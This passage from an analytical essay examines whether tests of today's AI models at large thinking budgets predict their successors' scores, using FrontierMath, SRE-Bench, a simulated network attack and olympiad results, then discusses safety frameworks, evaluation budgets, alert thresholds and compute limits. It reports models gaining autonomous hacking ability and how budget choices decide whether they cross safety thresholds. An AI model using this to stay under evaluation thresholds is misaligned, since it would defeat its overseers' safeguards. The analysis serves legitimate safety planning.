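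Preview forecasts are harder to mark because they are usually minimums. If today's model scores 46% with a large budget and someone predicts that successors will score at least that much, then 47% and 90% both count as hits. Without a deadline, the prediction can hardly fail. Adding a deadline and a probability helps, as in an 80% chance that a successor reaches 46% in a single attempt within six months. Forecasters often mark such predictions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. This prediction would get 0.04 if the successor reached 46% in time and 0.64 if it didn't.

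The table separates claims published beforehand from patterns noticed afterwards. It leaves out forecasts based on series of small models, such as OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score, because those extrapolate from how models improve with more training rather than more thinking.

| Claim | Published beforehand | Based on extra thinking |
|---|---|---|
| o3's ARC-AGI-1 result at ordinary prices in 2030 | Yes | Yes |
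| FrontierMath problems solved once will become reliable | Yes, but undated | Yes |
| 70% on FrontierMath by mid-2026 | Yes | No |
| 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026 | Yes | No |
| 7-minute tasks without written reasoning by 2028 | Yes | No |
| o1 and o3 need about three times their successors' tokens | No | Yes |
| Newer models pass older ones on a simulated network attack | No | Yes |
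| Public models catch up with the 2025 olympiad systems | No | Yes |
| An older model could reach the unit-distance disproof with more thinking | No | Yes |

Only two claims have a yes in both columns. The ARC-AGI-1 forecast got the direction right but was about four years too slow. The FrontierMath claim had no date, though Epoch AI published enough detail with it for others to check what happened next.

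### GPT-5's 32 attempts at FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) began the closest thing to a direct test of the preview claim. In October 2025 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, gave GPT-5 a total of 32 attempts at each of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, with up to a million tokens per attempt. The problems range from hard undergraduate ones to exploratory ones for advanced graduate students. Guessing hardly helps, because most answers are large integers or complicated expressions.

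| Attempts per problem | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Gain from the last doubling, points | – | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Each doubling added about one point less than the one before. If that continues, the next doubling will add half a point and later ones nothing, so Epoch AI rounded the ceiling to "below 50%". The data also fit fairly well if each gain is 0.7 times the previous one, in which case all further doublings together would add 3.5 points, for a ceiling of about 50%. Epoch AI couldn't rule out a curve that keeps rising slowly without limit.

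In a follow-up check, GPT-5 made another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved. All 1,000 attempts failed. That would be practically impossible if GPT-5 had a 1% chance of success on each attempt, but it would happen 37% of the time if the chance were 0.1%. So the check ruled out the possibility that many of the unsolved problems needed only slightly more than 32 attempts, but it did not show that the rest were impossible.

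Epoch AI then pooled these runs with 95 others by various models. Together, the models had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. They solved largely the same problems, and GPT-5's 32 runs added only one that no other model had solved. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent added 14, probably because it could search the web. To estimate a ceiling for all the models, Epoch AI added seven percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and another six for everything else, for a total of 70%. It regarded this as generous because it assumed that none of these gains would overlap.

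Epoch AI cautiously forecast that future models are more likely to solve a problem reliably if today's models can solve it at all. It had separately extrapolated the trend in scores to 70% in the first half of 2026, and it thought the 57% made that projection believable. It also suggested interpreting the eventual result by counting how much of the gain came from problems that some model had already solved.

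### One attempt by a later model

Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% in a single run in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. GPT-5 had needed four attempts per problem to solve about the same share. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in one run, about the same as GPT-5's estimated ceiling. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 145 problems in that run, 11 more than GPT-5 had solved in 32 attempts.

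The preview came true within five months, at least for the score. Whether it came true at an ordinary budget is less clear, because the Pro models are OpenAI's expensive versions. GPT-5.2 Pro's output tokens cost about 17 times as much as GPT-5's. If GPT-5.4 Pro was priced like GPT-5.2 Pro and wrote as much per attempt as GPT-5, one run cost as much as 17 runs of GPT-5, which is only a saving of about half compared with 32 runs. The more valuable change is that a user gets one answer and no longer needs an answer key to pick the right one out of 32.

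OpenAI's access to the problems may also have affected the scores. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has all 290 of these problems, with solutions to 237. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the 237 and 42% on the other 53. Epoch AI found that the difference could be due to chance, but the test would still be more useful to forecasters if most of the solutions had been withheld from OpenAI.

Tier 4, a separate set of research-level problems, gave a different result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in October 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the 48 private problems in one run and 17% across two runs. By then, all models combined had solved nine, or 19%. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 in a single run. At least nine of those were problems that no model had solved by October, or at least seven excluding two problems that Epoch AI repaired in January.

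October's solved problems were therefore a valid lower bound for Tier 4, but using them as an upper bound would have been a bad mistake, because the new score was twice as high. Part of the gain may not have come from the kind of mathematics the test was meant to measure, since GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved one new problem using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. The standard GPT-5.4 also solved 38% of Tier 4, but only with ten runs.

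### Errors in 42% of the problems

The benchmark later changed. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. OpenAI had found more mistakes than expected while testing its own models, according to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026). Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to screen for suspect problems, which mathematicians then reviewed one by one.

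The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and five removed problems in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and seven removed in Tier 4. These 147 problems make up 42% of the original 350.

In Tiers 1–3 alone, 128 of the 300 problems had errors. If all of those errors prevented right answers from getting credit, the highest possible score on the old version would have been 172 out of 300, or 57%. Models had solved the same share at least once by October 2025. On this reading, the models had already solved nearly every problem they could get credit for, and the curve flattened because of errors in the answer key.

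The true ceiling was probably higher than this calculation gives, because a model can work out what a misprinted problem was meant to say, or the misprint may concern a condition that the solution never uses. If half of the 128 errors had blocked a correct answer, the ceiling would have been 79%. If only the errors that the May review called fatal had done so, it would have been about 67%, close to the 70% that Epoch AI estimated from the runs.

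If a third of the 290 problems had errors that made them impossible to get right, those problems made up about three quarters of the 125 that no model had solved. Seven or eight of the ten unsolved problems in the check would then have been broken, and another 100 attempts at those couldn't have shown anything about GPT-5. In October Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that 20% of the set was probably out of reach for current models. That conclusion may not hold if a third of the problems had fatal errors.

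All the models scored higher as soon as the new version appeared, but their ranking stayed much the same. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with the top scores, 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The 87% score doesn't settle Epoch AI's question about where the gains would come from, because the totals don't show whether the model can solve more problems or the answer key improved. The new version has 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3, so 87% is about 248 of them. At most 165 of those had been solved by October 2025, which leaves at least 83 that hadn't. But Epoch AI corrected 123 problems, so those 83 could all be problems that were impossible to get right before.

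The same problem makes the comparison with the trend unreliable. On the old version, the best score in March 2026 was 50%, well short of the 70% that the trend projected for the first half of the year. On the new version, the best score in June was 17 points above that projection. Someone grading the projection could call it too high or too low depending on the version, and a score of 70% may not have been possible on the old one.

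Epoch AI could still recover a fair test from its records. The review left about 170 problems in Tiers 1–3 unchanged, so the old runs on those are still valid. Rescoring GPT-5's 32 runs on them would show where its curve really flattened, and comparing the results with later models' single runs would show which problems GPT-5 rarely solved but later models solve reliably. This would take little work, since no model has to run again.

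Tier 4 is no longer a useful test. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and 量子位 reports that it also solved the last problem that no model had solved before. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, models had solved only three of its problems, and Epoch AI suggested on its sample page that AI might not solve some of them for decades. That expert guess wasn't based on any curve, and it was off by far more than the forecasts based on sampling or on the trend.

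### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

Another pair of releases gives a cleaner comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results for one and four attempts on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does from its compiled form.

| Model | One attempt | Within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |

A forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol's successor, Astra, would score at least as high with one attempt at each task as Sol did with four would have been correct, and Astra beat that score by 19 points. Extending Sol's curve to more attempts gives a closer forecast if the gain per doubling stays constant. Sol gained 6.4 points each time the number of attempts doubled, and at that rate it would match Astra's single-attempt score at 32 attempts. But if each doubling adds only 0.7 times as much as the one before, which roughly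 fits GPT-5 on FrontierMath, Sol would level off at about 81%, below Astra's score. OpenAI published only two points on Sol's curve, too few to show whether the gains shrink.

Nobody made this forecast beforehand, so it is only a pattern noticed afterwards. The comparison does at least use one benchmark, one developer and a stated number of attempts. It doesn't give the number of tokens per attempt, so Astra may have used more or fewer tokens on its single attempt than GPT-5.6 Sol did on one of its four.

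The same announcement also compares the models by time. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol's best score was 65.7%, at about 75 minutes per task. Astra, the later model, clearly beat that, with 72.6% at about 40 minutes. Astra took a little over half as long, a much smaller difference than the factors of ten or more that Brown has in mind, though the times come from a simulation and the scores aren't equal.

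### A simulated attack on a company network

McFadyen and colleagues published curves on The Last Ones for five models released between September 2025 and April 2026. They scored each run by the share of the 32 steps it completed.

The two models whose curves levelled off were the oldest, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, which got much further. By the study's definition of a plateau, Mythos Preview's score hardly rose after 50 million tokens, half the cap, so it must have passed Sonnet 4.5's final score by then. In that sense, a later model matched the older model's high-budget score with fewer tokens.

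It is a weak success, though. Sonnet 4.5 also reached its final score well before 100 million tokens, so most of its budget did not raise its score. A fair exchange rate would compare the budgets at which the two models first reached that score. Defenders also needed to know whether a model would soon complete the whole attack, and running Sonnet 4.5 at great expense in September 2025 gave almost no hint that one would do so the following spring.

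The scores of the three models in between were still rising at the cap. Their "old high-budget score" therefore depends on where AISI happened to stop, and a larger cap would have given later models a higher score to match. AISI also tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed both simulated networks, so forecasts dated by a model's release need to specify which version was tested.

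### The 2025 mathematical olympiad

In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. The obvious forecast was that public models would soon do the same.

Public models did not match the gold-medal systems at first. Google soon released a variation of its system, Deep Think, to the public. By Google's own figures, it scored 61% on the problems where the original had scored 83%. Epoch AI gave the public version ten attempts at each of two problems from the 2024 olympiad, and it solved neither. One of them was rated 8 out of 10 for difficulty, the same as two problems that the gold-medal systems had solved.

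On slightly easier problems, GPT-5 trailed the gold-medal systems in reliability. It solved at least two thirds of the problems rated 6 or 7 in a single attempt, and it solved every one at least once in four attempts. The gold-medal systems solved all three problems rated 7 on their only attempt. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the methods behind those systems could close the gap for public models, which is the preview claim applied to a handful of problems.

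None of the gold-medal systems solved the sixth problem, which had a rating of 9. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's model recognised that it couldn't solve it. About 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra was solving nearly all of Tier 4, although a forecaster might have taken the systems' failure after hours of thinking as a sign that such problems were years away from being solved.

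That makes it very likely that public models have caught up with the systems of July 2025, but the test was different. Giving a new model the 2025 problems wouldn't help, because the solutions have been online since then. A fair check would use a later olympiad, state the budget per problem for both models, and allow for differences in difficulty between the exams.

### The unit-distance problem

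In May 2026, OpenAI published an inference scaling curve for a single open problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, alongside its disproof. After mathematicians had checked the disproof, OpenAI (2026) measured how often its models could find it with different amounts of thinking. The original disproof came from a general-purpose model, with no scaffold to search through strategies, that OpenAI had been trying on a collection of Erdős problems.

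The choice of problem limits what forecasters can predict from the curve. OpenAI measured this problem because a model had already solved it. The first problem a model solves in a collection is probably among the easiest for that model, so its success rate at a given budget is likely to be lower on the others. To predict how many Erdős problems models will solve next year, a forecaster would also need curves for the unsolved problems, even if most of those curves stayed at zero.

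Models trained after 20 May 2026 also can't cleanly confirm the preview, because the proof became public that day and may be in their training data. The best evidence about a smaller or larger budget still comes from models trained before then, such as GPT-5.5, which reached the disproof only after people steered it.

Epoch AI has since built FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems that were open in August 2026, which it describes in *AI in math*. A model has to prove or disprove each one in the proof-checking language Lean, within a fixed budget. This benchmark is better suited to the purpose because an open problem has no published solution to memorise, and a proof checker makes a faulty answer key far less likely. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems.

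Someone could run Astra on the other 66 problems now with a hundred times the standard budget, record which ones it solves, and keep the proofs private. If the next model solved mostly the same problems within the standard budget, that would be much stronger evidence for the preview claim than any of the evidence above.

### Two forecasts that left out thinking

Whether the inference scaling curve adds anything depends on how well simpler methods do. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made a forecast in early 2025 that used little more than release dates. It has two steps:

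1. Fit a straight line to the leading models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, against their release dates.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score.

To choose a method, they tested six on past results for 38 models, always fitting to earlier models and testing on later ones. The two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 points for the leading models, compared with 12.5 for an S-shaped curve fitted directly to release dates, which gives a skill of 0.24 by the formula above. A version that replaced the ratings with a summary of several benchmark scores had a slightly lower error of 8.2 points, but the agent forecasts needed data that was available for all the leading models. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because each test period included few leading models.

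They then predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. They expected 54% from a simple agent limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and 87% from the best agents anyone had built. At the time of the forecast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple agent and 62.2% in the best public one, which gave the model more tools or more computation.

Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and that was still about the best published score in January, so the higher forecast was about six points too high. On the benchmark's own leaderboard, which runs every model in the same minimal agent, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 74%. If that agent is comparable to the one in the forecast, the lower forecast was about 20 points too low.

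Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they left out recent advances in inference scaling. This proved true for simple agents but not for the best ones. A plausible explanation is that reasoning models had learned to do much of what elaborate agents used to add, such as checking their work and trying again. If so, the best agents of early 2025 were a fair guide to what simple agents would achieve within a year, since simple agents reached 74%, well above the 62.2% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored with an elaborate agent. The best agents' results gave a better minimum for simple agents than the trend did, but nobody had proposed them as a forecast.

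Forecasts based on score trends can also underestimate progress by a lot. *Think Fast* estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete half the time without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the median forecast was that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and the researchers expected it to reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, but even the low end of the full range, 8 minutes, exceeds the median forecast for 2028.

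MindStudio, a software company, reports that Astra scored 83% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 without written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol got the same score at its best thinking setting. If the figure for Astra is right, a later model matched its predecessor's score with almost no thinking, a far bigger reduction than in any of the comparisons above. However, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions, and it is hard to tell whether a model remembered an answer or worked it out when it doesn't show its reasoning.

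## Using the forecast in safety decisions

Safeguards such as monitoring and tighter security take time to build, and a developer that waits for test results on a finished model may not have enough. The forecast would help if tests of today's model could show, early enough, that its successor will need stronger safeguards. Regulators need the same warning, but they usually see a model later than its developer does.

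OpenAI had little warning of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

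### Reporting a curve instead of a score

In June 2026, Brown recommended that evaluators test a model at several budgets, project its score to larger ones and state how uncertain the projection is. In the abstract of a later talk, Brown also proposed updating developers' safety frameworks "to account for realistic high-compute use".

A report might list measured scores at $100, $1,000 and $10,000 per task, then give an 80% range for the score at $100,000. Someone could later run a few tasks at $100,000 each and check whether the score falls within that range.

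AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports reach and reliability at each. This helps distinguish a weak model from one that ran out of tokens. The institute is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising as the budget grows.

An evaluator can roughly estimate the token budget a task needs from how long it would take a skilled person. On hacking and software tasks, AISI finds that the tokens an agent needs grow as a power of that time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1. If a safety threshold concerns attacks that would take an expert 40 hours, and the evaluator's budget is just enough for two-hour tasks, testing for those attacks takes about 8 to 20 times as many tokens. Until the budget is that large, a failure is almost no evidence that the model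 lacks the ability.

Whether a model appears to cross a threshold can depend on the token budget used in the test. AISI estimates that the best models can complete hacking tasks of about two hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million. If a developer set its threshold at eight hours, the same model would fall well below it with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one.

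Forecasts for a whole set of dangerous tasks are probably safer to rely on than forecasts for a single task. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

### What the developers' frameworks require

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a framework for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing what an adversary could get out of a model, using the "highest-capability tier of system settings" and the best available scaffolds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls for "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". Neither company's evaluation rules specify a budget in tokens or dollars, so the amount of compute used in testing can vary widely. A product's highest setting may use far less compute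 than someone can buy by running thousands of agents, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, includes a cost limit in one threshold, the one for automated AI research. The company will consider it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". Because the threshold specifies a cost, a forecaster can estimate when a model will reach it. If today's model could do the work at 50 times the cost of the staff, the cost would have to fall tenfold to meet the threshold. That would take one release at the low end of Brown's guess, or three releases if each cuts the cost threefold.

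Google has the most explicit safety margin. It sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that it should have warning when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or move these thresholds "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". It may also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but a company under pressure to release could use up its safety margin this way. The rules don't set the size of the buffer.

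The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current version relies on written arguments about risk. Anthropic publishes these every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models. Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

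Under its framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a system "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", and requires extra protection during development for models "forecasted to reach Critical capability". The passages that set these duties don't describe how to make the forecast. In 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, 11 days after the first warning about Astra, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it.

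OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would have to include some forecast of the model's abilities, since the finished model won't exist yet. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

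### Setting a safety margin

A developer could calculate a margin from how much a well-funded attacker could spend on one task, the exchange rate between releases, and the time the warning has to cover.

The budget depends on how much an attacker can spend on each target. In one of Anthropic's threat models, a weapons programme has "millions of dollars available". A hacking group with $1 million that wants to attack 100 targets can spend $10,000 on each. If it cares about only one target, it can spend the full $1 million there, and the evaluator should look much further along the curve.

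The warning has to cover the wait until the next evaluation plus the time it takes to build the safeguards. If a model is just below the trigger today, work on the safeguards won't start until after the next evaluation. If the wait and the work each take four months and a new model arrives every three months, two new models will arrive before the safeguards are ready.

With a horizontal shift, the score to expect after n releases is today's score at a budget of

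attacker's budget × rⁿ,

where r is the exchange rate per release. If today's score rises by b points per tenfold increase in budget, the developer should raise the alarm when the score at the attacker's budget reaches

trigger = danger threshold − b × n × log₁₀(r).

Suppose stronger safeguards become necessary when a model completes 50% of a set of simulated attacks at $10,000 each, and b is ten points.

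| Exchange rate per release | Equivalent budget, one release | Trigger, one release | Equivalent budget, two releases | Trigger, two releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $30,000 | 45% | $90,000 | 40% |
| 10 | $100,000 | 40% | $1 million | 30% |
| 30 | $300,000 | 35% | $9 million | 20% |

A model that scores 38% at $10,000 today is below the two-release trigger at an exchange rate of 3 but well above it at a rate of 10 or 30. The developer's choice of exchange rate therefore determines whether work on safeguards starts now or at the next evaluation.

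A rate of 30 is plausible, since the SRE-Bench scores suggest a rate of about 32 between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, though there is little evidence for that estimate.

A developer could avoid extrapolating the curve by testing at the equivalent budget, but this soon becomes unaffordable. One run on each of 50 tasks costs $4.5 million at $90,000 per task and $450 million at $9 million per task. At the higher exchange rates, the developer has to extrapolate, and errors in the slope matter as much as errors in the exchange rate. If the slope b is 15 instead of 10, the two-release trigger at an exchange rate of 10 falls from 30% to 20%. The margin would need to be larger still if the successor has a steeper curve than today's model.

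### False plateaus and false alarms

The formula fails badly when today's curve is flat. When b is zero, the margin is also zero, so the developer raises no alarm until a model has reached the danger threshold. But the curve may start rising with more thinking, and even if it doesn't, the successor may still perform better than today's model.

A developer can guard against this by basing a minimum margin on the gains between past releases. If the largest recent gain between two releases at the same budget was 12 points, the trigger for two releases in the example should be no higher than 26%, however flat the curve looks. This minimum doesn't depend on how the model improves with more thinking, so it is appropriate when the curve provides no useful information.

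The opposite mistake is to raise an alarm over a score that real users couldn't achieve. Suppose the 38% came from runs with oracle feedback, and the same model scores 25% without it. If the slope is the same in both cases, the two-release trigger of 30% applies to both, and the model is above it only with feedback. The developer then has to judge whether an attacker could tell a successful attempt from a failed one.

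Hackers can often check which of many candidate exploits work, because each one either gives them access or doesn't. Someone trying to develop a biological weapon would find it much harder to check a thousand candidate plans, since each check could take weeks of laboratory work. AISI thinks gains from extra thinking may be weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy.

But a false alarm about today's model may still be an accurate forecast for the next one. During training, a developer often has a verifier that users later lack, such as an answer key or a simulated network that registers a successful break-in. Training with that verifier can make rare successes more common, so the successor's users may succeed without checking many attempts. It therefore seems best to judge today's release by the score without feedback, and to treat the score with feedback as a warning about the successor.

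How much evidence should trigger an alarm depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the probability that an unprotected successor will cross the threshold, preparing is worthwhile when

p × cost of being unprepared > (1 − p) × cost of preparing needlessly.

If being unprepared is 20 times as bad as preparing unnecessarily, the developer should start preparing once p, the probability that the preparations will be needed, exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. OpenAI's phrase "appears likely" suggests a probability above 50%, and waiting for that would mean starting much too late under this assumption.

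The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computation, according to Constantin. That is a large burden, but a much smaller one than halting development, which OpenAI's 2025 framework requires for a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A developer could reasonably start designing safeguards and testing at larger budgets when p is 5%, and require much stronger evidence before it stops training.

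### Whether limits on training compute still work

Regulators can apply a threshold on training compute before a model exists, without forecasting its scores. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025 used 10²⁶. These thresholds depend on training compute being a fair guide to what a model can do, and it is a less reliable guide when models can do better by thinking longer.

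Ord set out the problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). As a rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in thinking improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times as much thinking would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶, although its training compute is below both thresholds. Ord concluded that this could "derail" governance by training compute. The version published by the Centre for the Governance of AI uses the softer phrase "potentially undermine".

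Ruiloba Portilla, a MIRI fellow, finds almost the same exchange rate, since trading 1.4 tenfold increases in thinking for one in training is equivalent to trading one in thinking for about 0.7 in training. Ruiloba Portilla and Ord differ mainly on how far thinking can substitute for training. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds remain useful, because scores level off and models with more training score higher at any thinking budget, but that regulators should allow for some gain from thinking. Ord also saw plateaus as the main limit on the problem, but expected developers to keep pushing them back.

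The right threshold depends heavily on where the plateau is. Suppose a regulator wants to cover every model that could perform like one trained with 10²⁶ operations and given an ordinary thinking budget. If extra thinking is useful up to 100 times that budget, Ord's rule puts the threshold at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If it is useful up to 1,000 times, the threshold falls to about 8 × 10²³ and would cover many more harmless models.

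Ruiloba Portilla's plateaus may be too low for this purpose because the analysis leaves out repeated sampling with filtering, one of the main ways to use a very large budget when a verifier is available.

Counting thinking towards the limit is difficult, because a regulator would have to monitor how people use a model as well as how a developer trains it. Ord describes this as a move from regulating dangerous objects to regulating dangerous uses. One compromise would keep the threshold at 10²⁶ and add a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long thinking. Nearly all leading models now have such training, so the lower threshold would apply to them.

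Some consequences Ord describes would make regulation easier. If each task takes 100 times as much thinking, a developer's chips can run only 1% as many tasks at once, so a new model has less immediate impact. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than those workers, which would give researchers and governments time to study them. Someone who stole a model would still have to pay for its thinking. These benefits last only while the capability stays expensive.

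Distilling the results of long thinking into new models could end that period quickly, and it also weakens limits on training. Ruiloba Portilla considers this worry harder to dismiss than the one about users having models think longer. The cost of running one well-known set of benchmarks fell by a median of 73-fold a year, so generating such training data is getting much cheaper. But public data can't show whether developers are repeating this process to make each model better than the last.

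MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training runs above 10²³. The strictness of the second limit depends on whether it counts the computation used to generate training data. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as generating one with a model of the same size. If a developer has a model generate solutions and trains on only one in 100, generating them all takes about 33 times as much computation as the training. If the limit left out generation, the developer could use its whole allowance of 10²³ operations on training and another 3.3 × 10²⁴ on generation.

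The alternative is to set limits by capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal that would require developers to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of shared thresholds. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity doesn't measure how much a model gains from long thinking, so the other tests would need to include scores at large thinking budgets.

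Ord points out that if developers use most of their extra thinking inside training, their best unreleased models could become far more capable than the public ones without outsiders knowing. Outsiders might then run an expensive test on the best public model to forecast a successor that the developer already has. Ord therefore sees great value in requiring developers to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans to increase them.
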